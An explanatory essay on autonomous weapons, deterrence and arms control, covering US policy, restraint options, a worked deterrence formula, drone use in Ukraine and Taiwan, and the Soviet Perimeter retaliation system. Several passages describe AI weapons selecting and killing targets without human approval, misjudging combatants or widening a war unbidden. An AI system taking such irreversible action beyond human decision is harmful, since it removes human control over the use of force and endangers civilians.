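# Deterrence and Restraint in AI Weapons: Should a State Hold Back Alone, Together with Rivals, or Not at All?

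## The weapons, the choices and the dispute

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Several armies are developing such weapons, at least one has probably used them in battle, and governments have argued about limits on them at the United Nations since 2014. Much of the argument is about ethics and the laws of war. The rest is about whether a state that holds back makes itself a target, or whether states end up in more danger if they all arm themselves this way. Governments asked the same questions about battleships, poison gas and nuclear warheads. The answers depend a good deal on which weapon a state gives up and on what terms.

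### Which weapons are in dispute

A commander could launch a few hundred small drones over a stretch of border, each with four rotors, an explosive charge, a camera and a processor. Each drone would search for people and attack anyone its software classes as an armed enemy. The drones would need no radio link, and nobody would approve the individual attacks. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, Klare (2019) describes almost this case, a drone set free to attack whatever matches "adult male armed with gun". He points out that a human is still involved, because somebody launched the drone.

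Most drones in the war in Ukraine work differently. A pilot flies a first-person-view drone using the picture from its camera, and a commander decides whether it strikes. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one such drone. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Nearly all of them depend on the link to the operator, and most crash or drift off course if the enemy jams it. This weakness and the number of people needed are the main military reasons for wanting drones that choose their own targets.

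Automatic defences are much older. The American Phalanx gun, which many warships carry, can fire by itself at incoming missiles and aircraft. Klare does not class it as an autonomous weapon because it cannot go out and search for targets, and because a crew is always there to take over. A strict reader could still call it autonomous, since nobody approves each shot in automatic mode. But it fires at targets close to its own ship, and few critics of autonomous weapons object to it.

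Some military AI advises people and does not fire weapons. The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps staff find targets, and people decide what to do with the results. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover this general kind of software once it can pick targets and assign weapons to them without an operator. It argues that the lethal decision would then happen in the software rather than in the drone. The wider term "AI-enabled military capability" covers Maven, the border drones and every other military use of AI.

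Weapons that do meet the definition have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, circles over an area for hours and destroys the enemy radars it finds. Detecting their radio emissions is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that Russia deployed a newer weapon, the V2U, in February 2025 and that it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. How well it does so is unclear. CSIS writes in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

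Some of this confusion is about words, because states have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The US Department of Defense sorts weapons by the operator's role. A person is "in the loop" if they select the target or group of targets, "on the loop" if they watch and can stop the attack, and "out of the loop" if neither is needed. But the same machine can move between these classes. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes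 that the drones were acting autonomously. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends partly on how its operators decide to use it, which an outsider may not be able to see.

### Deterrence and arms control

The political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke define deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Sacks (2023) applies this definition to autonomous weapons in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. Deterrence takes two forms. In deterrence by denial, a state makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by deploying drones that convince a neighbour's generals their infantry could not cross the border. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens harm in return, such as drone strikes on the neighbour's barracks and headquarters if the neighbour seizes a border town. Punishment depends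 more on credibility, meaning how strongly the opponent believes the state will carry out its threat.

The same few hundred drones could serve either purpose. They could also support an invasion, and the neighbour has to take that into account.

Arms control is cooperation between states, often hostile ones, to limit the weapons they build, keep, deploy or use. The aim is usually to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Arms control does not require trust or friendship, and it does not replace deterrence. A state that agrees to do without person-hunting drones still has artillery, piloted drones and soldiers, and these may be enough to deter its neighbour, though that is one of the points in dispute.

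### From building freely to giving the weapon up

A state planning the border drones has at least six options. They differ in how much the state gives up and whether its restraint depends on anyone else's.

It can build without restriction. The drones then go to the front as soon as they work, with no special testing, no limit on where they hunt and no official who has to approve them. CSIS describes Russia as developing the V2U free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western forces accept. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pushed in the same direction without going all the way. In a January 2026 speech that NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes, he called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which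 an AI system does what its makers intend.)

The formal American position is to build autonomous weapons under national rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not ban these weapons, contrary to many news reports. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. Under such rules the border drones would have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who tries to fool them, and would have to stop or ask an operator if they could not finish an attack within the set time and area. Three senior officials would have to approve development and three would have to approve fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if the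 military need is urgent.

A state can tighten or loosen rules of this sort as it wishes. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved the same month to put the "human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the standard harder for a later administration to drop. Practice can also lag behind policy. NPR reports that congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and four of them said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Those guidelines are in a memo separate from the directive, and the sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects.

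National rules have not stopped work on AI weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the budget request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants a new four-star command for such weapons to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

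A more cautious state could take a limited first step alone, known as a unilateral initiative. It might announce that for one year an operator will approve every drone attack on a person, invite its neighbour to do the same, and drop the limit if the neighbour does the opposite. The state keeps the drones, the factory and the software, so it gives up little and can easily reverse the step. This also weakens the step as a signal, and the neighbour has only the state's word that an operator is approving the attacks.

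Limits can instead be conditional from the start. For example, two neighbours might both keep person-hunting drones out of a strip along their border, with each free to bring them back if it catches the other cheating. This is mutual restraint, and it can rest on a signed text, an informal understanding or mere habit. Public declarations can help establish such habits, although many contain no such condition. The United States issued one on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Klare describes a French and German proposal for another, with a non-binding code of conduct. Supporters of a ban replied that this would not stop an arms race, while the proposal's defenders thought nothing stronger was achievable.

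A binding treaty turns mutual restraint into law. One route is a new protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members banned blinding laser weapons that way in 1995. A treaty might outlaw the border drones because they hunt people but allow similar drones that attack only tanks, or it might allow both but limit where and when they operate. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard complains that diplomats talk as if the only options were "ban or bust". In his research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he found officials considering a wider range of options, including small steps that might later lead to law.

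Finally, a state can renounce the drones whatever its neighbour does, which is unilateral disarmament in the proper sense. It scraps the ones it has, closes the programme and does not reopen it when the neighbour's drones appear across the border.

### Who asks for unilateral disarmament?

Hardly anyone prominent in this debate asks for that last option as a general policy. "Unilateral disarmament" is mostly a critics' term for restraint, and it fits the argument, made in the manifesto of the software company Palantir, that adversaries will build AI weapons regardless. The campaigns themselves ask for rules that bind everyone. In November 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of governments in favour. Some of what campaigners ask for does overlap with one-sided restraint. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the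 United States to work for a treaty and also to adopt prohibitions in its own law, and did not make the second request conditional on the first.

The critics have a better point about who would sign. If the state in the example joins ninety others in banning person-hunting drones and its neighbour stays out, it has disarmed alone with respect to that neighbour. The other ninety signatures may still help by making the drones harder to buy or more shameful to use, and the state could have made its own membership depend on the neighbour's. The concern is a current one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the two governments resisted a mandate to negotiate one at the CCW conference that November.

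### Where the camps differ

People who want to build quickly believe that rivals are already building, that the side with better autonomous weapons will win more battles and deter more attacks, and that experience comes only with use. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Some also argue, as the US government did in a 2018 paper, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. People who want limits believe that machines will misjudge who is a combatant, that a race will push armies to field weapons before they understand them, and that fast-moving machines could widen a war without anyone choosing to. Many people are somewhere in between, and would accept automated missile defence but not the border drones.

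Some of the disagreement is moral, and no evidence will settle it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called machines that autonomously target humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". Anyone who takes that literally has a reason to give up the border drones even if the neighbour keeps its own. Most of the security argument, however, depends on facts.

The most important question in the dispute is probably how rivals respond. American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If the competitors reason the same way, each side's restraint could support the other's, and a bargain is possible. If they would build the weapons anyway, a state that held back would not lead them to do the same.

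The choice also depends on how much a state loses by going without AI weapons. It loses little if piloted drones can defend its border, but it may lose a great deal if its neighbour can jam them all. The answer can change within months as jamming and counter-jamming improve.

The danger of escalation also varies with the weapon. Klare's most worrying case is a swarm that hunts missile submarines or mobile launchers, because Russia or China might fire its nuclear missiles early for fear of losing them. Drones that hunt infantry don't threaten a nuclear arsenal, though they might still start a border war by mistake. The case for banning one of these weapons therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

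Someone also has to be able to check whether a state is keeping its promise of restraint. If the same drone can wait for an operator's approval one day and operate without it the next, a neighbouring state can't tell by counting drones whether the promise is being kept.

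## How a deterrent threat works, and what AI changes in it

A neighbour that can't predict what the border drones will do must still decide whether to attack. A simple calculation shows where AI weapons help deter an attack and where they don't.

### The attacker's calculation

Suppose the neighbour's leaders are thinking of seizing a border town. Attacking pays if

pG − C − rH > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is what the leaders gain if it does. C is the loss from the fighting itself, r is the chance that the defender retaliates, and H is the harm the retaliation would do. G, C and H are in the same invented units, and zero is the value of leaving things as they are.

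| | p | r | pG − C − rH | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 − 20 − 30 | +10, attack |
| Denial | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 − 20 − 30 | −10, no attack |
| Punishment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 − 20 − 48 | −8, no attack |

In every row G is 100, C is 20 and H is 60. At the starting point the attack is worth 10, so the leaders go ahead. Under denial, the leaders think the assault would probably fail because of the defender's drones, and p falls to 0.4. Under punishment, the town is as easy to take as before, but the leaders now think retaliation very likely, and r rises to 0.8. Either change is enough to deter the attack, since with everything else at its starting value, the attack's worth becomes negative once p drops below 0.5 or r rises above about 0.67.

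All five numbers are the attacker's estimates. Even excellent weapons won't deter a neighbour whose generals think the weapons are poor. Leaders also miscalculate, or attack because they fear losing power at home, so the formula is useful for understanding what a weapon changes, but not for predicting whether a state will attack.

The attacker can buy AI weapons too. Sacks argues that replacing soldiers with machines lowers the expected loss of life, and with it the political barrier to starting an operation. This lowers C in the formula. If the neighbour sends drones ahead of its infantry and C drops from 20 to 8, the attack that denial had made unprofitable is worth 40 − 8 − 30, or +2, and the leaders attack. Whether AI weapons strengthen deterrence therefore depends on whether the defender's weapons lower the value of attacking by more than the attacker's weapons raise it, which can differ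 from one border to the next.

### What a threat needs

A deterrent threat can fail even if the defender has good weapons. The defender needs the capability to carry out the threat, and the attacker has to understand it, believe the defender will act on it, and expect the defender to know whom to blame. The attacker also needs some assurance that it will be left alone if it holds back. AI weapons probably help most with capability, but they make several of the other conditions harder to meet.

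Drones that keep working under jamming, with few operators, give a small army more capability than it could otherwise field, but the army may not know how much more. Sacks points out that commanders can trust an autonomous weapon only in the conditions its test data and scenarios cover, and real combat often falls outside them. An enemy might also hack the software. A defender could spend heavily on the border drones and still not know whether they had lowered p to 0.4 or left it at 0.6.

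A threat's credibility depends partly on what the defender has at stake. Sacks describes two ways to make a threat credible, both identified by the political scientist James Fearon. Leaders can tie their own hands, for instance by publicly promising to respond, so that backing down would damage them. They can also sink costs in advance by stationing forces abroad. The United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 so that a Soviet invasion would have to go through American soldiers. A few hundred drones would have been a weaker pledge, since few voters would demand a war over wrecked machines. But leaders may find it easier to order retaliation that puts no pilots at risk, and a rival who knows this should raise its estimate of r. A defender could also automate the retaliation, but that creates other dangers.

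Deterrent signals get harder to interpret when software advises the people sending them. In The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*, Nishank Motwani, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a scenario in which an American AI surveillance system concludes that a Chinese exercise is the prelude to an attack on Taiwan. The system recommends sending aircraft carriers, and the US government sends them. Chinese leaders cannot tell whether the carriers are responding to the exercise or have another purpose, or how much of the decision a machine made. The two countries already disagree about what counts as a deterrent signal. According to Sacks, some Chinese military writers discuss deterring an opponent with a limited use of force, which the opponent could easily mistake for the start of a war.

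Attribution matters for punishment because a defender can't retaliate without knowing who attacked. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI could make attackers harder to identify. The paper comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Satellites detect missile launches and forensic scientists can trace nuclear material, so a nuclear attacker can't expect to escape blame. A sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon might be much harder to trace, and AI-generated disinformation could confuse the search for the attacker.

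Suppose the defender would retaliate with a probability of 0.8 if it knew who was responsible, but has only an even chance of finding out. Then r in the formula is 0.4, and the attack is worth 60 − 20 − 24, or +16. A drone assault on a border town would leave little doubt about who launched it, but there would be more doubt about a dozen drones built from commercial parts and launched from a parked lorry. Denial doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, since a defender can shoot down a drone without knowing who sent it.

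The last condition is built into the formula, which sets the value of not attacking at zero. That is right only if the neighbour expects to be safe when it holds back. If its leaders think the defender will soon use the drones against them anyway, holding back is worth −15, and an attack worth −10 is the better choice. AI weapons make it hard to reassure a neighbour because a software update can turn border defences into support for an invasion without any visible sign. A defender can offer some reassurance by choosing drones with too short a range to threaten the neighbour's cities.

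### The display problem

Governments count one another's missile silos, submarines and tanks by satellite, and sometimes parade their own weapons through their capitals. Motwani observes that there is no equivalent way to measure AI capability. Two drones that look identical may differ completely in how well they find targets. American plans will make a drone's appearance an even weaker guide to its performance. One aim of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group is software that it can load onto any cheap drone frame, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). A rival that counts the frames learns how many drones might attack, but little about how many would hit their targets.

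Suppose the defender secretly improves its software, so that the neighbour's true chance of taking the town falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The neighbour still estimates p at 0.6, so the attack still looks worth +10 and it attacks, although the true value is now −10. The secret improvement doesn't deter the attack, though it may help the defender win the battle.

The defender could hold a demonstration instead. The neighbour then lowers its estimate to 0.4 and calls off the attack. But the neighbour's engineers study the footage, conclude that the drones find targets by body heat, and issue the infantry with insulated cloaks. If that brings p back up to 0.55, the attack is worth +5. The demonstration has then deterred the neighbour only until it found the countermeasure, and the defender has lost a surprise it might have wanted in wartime. The defender could reveal less by showing the hits and hiding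 the method, though the neighbour might then suspect that the test was staged.

Sacks favours revealing new autonomous weapons. If the United States showed one in a large exercise, he argues, China would probably infer that the Americans were hiding something better. That is plausible because the United States has a long record of secret weapons programmes. A small state would benefit less if it was clearly showing the best it had.

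Sacks also raises the opposite possibility, that a rival might hold back because it fears an unknown ability. There is little evidence for this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes war games in which 29 people with at least ten years in national security work managed a crisis with a fictional rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capability and the other did not. The two groups' first responses showed no statistically significant difference, although the uninformed group worried more and made more diplomatic approaches. With so few players, only a large effect would have shown up. All of them were also protecting an ally, so the result may not apply to a government planning an attack.

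Large numbers of weapons are easier to display than software, because factories, budgets and warehouses are visible. The Pentagon has so far advertised its numbers, but officials have said little about what its autonomous warfare group has achieved (DefenseScoop, 2026). A state may do better to display its ability to adapt. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth, announcing the planned command in September 2026, said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". A state could demonstrate this ability by beating a different countermeasure in each of several exercises. A rival would then gain less from defeating any one version of the software, because it would expect a new version soon.

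### Does it take AI weapons to deter AI weapons?

A deterrent threat does not require the defender's weapons to resemble the attacker's. A neighbour that invades with autonomous drones still has barracks, bridges and an economy that artillery or ordinary missiles can damage. Armies have prepared to answer poison gas with gas, but retaliation with other weapons can be just as painful.

Punishment need not match in cost or sophistication either. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones made from off-the-shelf frames and improvised explosives. *The Arsenal of Autonomy* (Hanacek and Richards) puts Russia's losses at more than a third of its nuclear-capable bombers, which is close to Ukraine's own claim but higher than outside estimates. Even by the lower estimates, a country without nuclear weapons used cheap drones to seriously damage a nuclear power's strategic forces.

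The argument for matching is stronger if the attacker's AI could destroy or neutralise the defender's means of retaliating. Generous and colleagues take this danger seriously, partly because the existing American deterrent changes slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. An adversary using AI to search for weaknesses might move faster. But their remedy is for the United States to prepare many different means of attack that would not all fail for the same reason, and they expect AI to help find them. They concede that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

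A threat to bombard the neighbour's capital is not very believable as a response to a small attack, such as sending twenty drones to destroy a border post, so r will be low. The defender needs some way to respond on a similar scale, but not necessarily with autonomous weapons, since piloted drones or artillery would usually be enough.

A defender most clearly needs automation of its own to defeat a drone attack and so deter by denial, because people cannot aim quickly enough at several hundred drones arriving together. The weapon it needs is one that shoots down drones, such as a cheaper version of the Phalanx gun, and this weapon need not search for people. A state could therefore give up person-hunting drones and still have automated air defences. A state without any AI-enabled military capability would probably be at a serious disadvantage, but it does not follow that it needs every kind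 of weapon its rivals have. Advocates of rapid building often conflate these two claims.

### Drones for the Taiwan Strait

The best-known proposal for denial with massed drones concerns Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. An invasion fleet would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is roughly 100 miles wide. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to fill the strait with unmanned weapons that would hold up an invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. In the formula, the drones would lower p by stopping ships from landing troops and raise C by sinking some of them. An American diplomat has since urged Taiwan to build its own "hornet's nest" of drones to deter a conflict, Ben Blanchard reported in *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict* (2026).

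*Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026) reports that Taiwan's army has received around 2,000 Altius-600 drones, which can fly 99 miles and carry a nine-pound warhead. They fill the gap in range between its long-range anti-ship missiles and its short-range artillery. In June 2026 Taiwanese troops used them against targets at sea for the first time. A month earlier, American forces in the Philippines had fired one-way attack drones at targets representing Chinese amphibious vehicles. These exercises also show other states what the drones can do. Taiwan's autonomous swarms are at an earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* describes completed flight simulations, with trials over the sea still to come.

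Two thousand drones is not many. If Chinese ships and aircraft shot down 80 percent of them, 400 would get through, and some of those would miss or be jammed. Nine pounds of explosive can wreck a landing craft or a radar but is unlikely to sink a big transport. The plan depends on Taiwan having many more drones, and having them before a war starts, because resupply across a contested sea would be difficult.

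The United States has struggled to produce expendable drones in large numbers. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which was to field them as a counter to China. DroneXL (2026) writes that the programme struggled to meet its targets, and that the *Wall Street Journal* reported a string of test failures in September 2025. According to Defense One, officials found that many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The drones they chose had technical faults, worked poorly with military command systems, and cost too much to build quickly in quantity. Replicator also never obtained software that could direct large swarms of different drones, and it had no budget line of its own. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and moved the work to its new autonomous warfare group.

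Most of the roughly $54 billion requested for that group is in doubt. Defense One reports that only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget. The rest depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down what is probably the same money, including $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defending against them, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

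In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's draft defence budget moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money into regular spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Of that, $9.4 billion is for the Golden Dome missile shield, and the rest has to cover munitions as well as drones. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would have to consider giving up some expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026).

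Smaller drones are closer to delivery. Oliverio describes a $1 billion Army programme to buy about 340,000 of them over two years, or roughly $3,000 each. The Army expected tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October, Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones "this year", which is faster than the Army's schedule unless he meant the fiscal year that had just begun. Drones at that price are mostly short-range weapons for infantry. They could help defend Taiwan's beaches if they were already on the island, but they could not reach a fleet in the middle of the strait.

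### What the war in Ukraine shows

Ukraine offers much better evidence than any exercise. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones carry out more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). His figure is higher than CSIS's 80 percent, and he was arguing for a new "Army of Robots" at the time. Either figure shows how heavily the armies rely on drones, but not how much ground the drones have saved or how many attacks they have stopped.

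The war also provides little direct evidence about deterrence. Ukraine had only a small drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022, so nobody knows whether a large drone force would have prevented the invasion. Drones have since increased the losses from attacking, but Russia has continued to attack. A government that already has an army in the field and its reputation at stake may accept losses that would have deterred it at the start. Massed drones can raise C and lower p for an army on land, but how much they would deter a leader who has not yet attacked is still a guess.

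Some Ukrainian drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of the armed forces, but its experience weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to adopt autonomy. The cable does limit the drone's range, and it can snag or break.

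Countermeasures improve too. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that its forces were shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones, as Fenbert reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". For denial, this means that a defender can stop most of a drone attack, but an attacker with enough cheap drones can keep attacking despite losing most of them. The balance is also fragile. In October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) had warned that failures in the Starlink satellite network threatened Ukraine's progress.

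Drones in the Ukraine war are less autonomous than much talk of robot war suggests, though their autonomy is rising. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide drones onto them. Often an operator picks the target and the software flies the last stretch. She judges that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

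Russia may achieve autonomous target selection sooner in its long-range attacks. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She writes that some Russian designs can also choose their own targets. Analysts she cites think Russia is using its recent daytime raids, which are less effective than night raids, to train and calibrate such systems. Autonomous guidance does not imply autonomous target selection, however, since a drone can guide itself to fixed coordinates.

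Piloted or partly automated weapons therefore account for most of what drones have achieved in Ukraine. This supports using cheap drones for denial more than it supports letting them choose whom to kill. Piloted drones would be harder to use in the Taiwan Strait, because a control cable would not reach across it and China would try to jam every radio link. But a landing ship at sea is far easier to distinguish from civilian ships than a soldier in a village is from civilians, so a state could accept autonomous attacks on warships there and still refuse to build drones that select people as targets.

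## Automated retaliation and the credibility of threats

A state that rivals suspect of bluffing can try to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of this during the Cold War. Computers seem to offer a way to do it literally.

### Giving up the choice

Suppose two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack. If one threatens nuclear war over a border town, the other has good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that the threat becomes believable if the state making it can no longer choose to back down. He compared such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

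A milder version leaves the outcome partly to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Schelling's example of two climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but a climber who moves closer to the edge makes a fatal slip more likely for both, and the other may give in to end the danger. Governments have created similar risks by putting missiles on high alert or letting lower-ranking officers launch them. In these cases a person still has to decide to fire, whereas an automated system would fire whenever its conditions were met, even if firing no longer served any purpose.

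The same logic applies to the border drones. With an even chance of retaliation, seizing the town was worth +10 to the neighbour. If the defender programs its drones to strike the neighbour's barracks as soon as troops cross the border, and the neighbour believes this, the chance of retaliation, r, might rise to 0.95. The attack would then be worth 60 − 20 − 57 = −17.

But the neighbour may not believe that retaliation is automatic. Unlike a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other throw out the steering wheel, the neighbour can't see whether the software is running or whether the defender has kept a way to switch it off, as a sensible defender would want to. A program also needs an exact trigger, and an attacker who learns what it is can stay just short of it, for instance by sending soldiers without uniforms. If both sides automate their retaliation, neither can back down.

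### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand, which came into service in 1985. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, relying largely on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it.

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. The rest of the time it is dormant.
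2. Sensors measuring seismic shocks, radiation and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect one, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If the links work and no more signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because someone is presumably alive to order retaliation.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
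5. If the people there decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and radio firing orders to the nuclear missiles that have survived.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a November 13, 1984 test of the last step. A command rocket flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched automatically towards Kamchatka. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, gives people a much smaller part than Yarynich does. In his account, a small team carries out some mechanical procedures and everything else is automatic.

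Former Soviet officials also contradict one another. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed many of them for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in 1992 that the automatic system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button. Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues a year later that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it was never built. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) left the question open when they published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

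The witnesses broadly agree that the command rockets existed, but disagree mainly about whether sensors could launch them without a human decision. Yarynich says the high command rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985, which fits Surikov's account. Perimeter therefore probably left the launch decision to a person in the bunker, though all of this evidence comes from the memories of a few men.

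Perimeter did little to make Soviet threats more believable, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson he had never heard of it. Two of Thompson's Soviet sources say its purpose was to restrain their own leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit. A leader who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the signal was real and he died. Without it, he might have launched at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

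### The 1983 false alarm

Soviet leaders had reason to want the extra time. On September 26, 1983, their satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre, judged the report to be an error and told his superiors so. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

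The common claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed it before anyone could order a launch. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had also picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. In this case the radar would have found nothing. Still, Petrov could not be sure what his superiors would do, and his judgment was the first check on the computer's mistake.

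The incident is strong evidence against letting a machine fire on warning of an attack. It is weaker evidence against Perimeter, whose sensors looked for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to confuse with something else.

### Testing an automated threat

No state is known to have openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so the evidence on whether one would work comes from surveys. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain. All used a story set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or the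 deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions add that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat rated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide himself. In the first group, 20 percent "strongly opposed" crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent in the second. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of each group supported crossing it.

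The wording of the first experiment may have contributed to its results, since it stated outright that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out that sentence. The automated threat was again more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment had 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions in random order. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet the MPs thought the automated threat no more likely to be carried out, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment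 did not test either explanation. Because each MP read both versions, some may also have reacted to the contrast between them.

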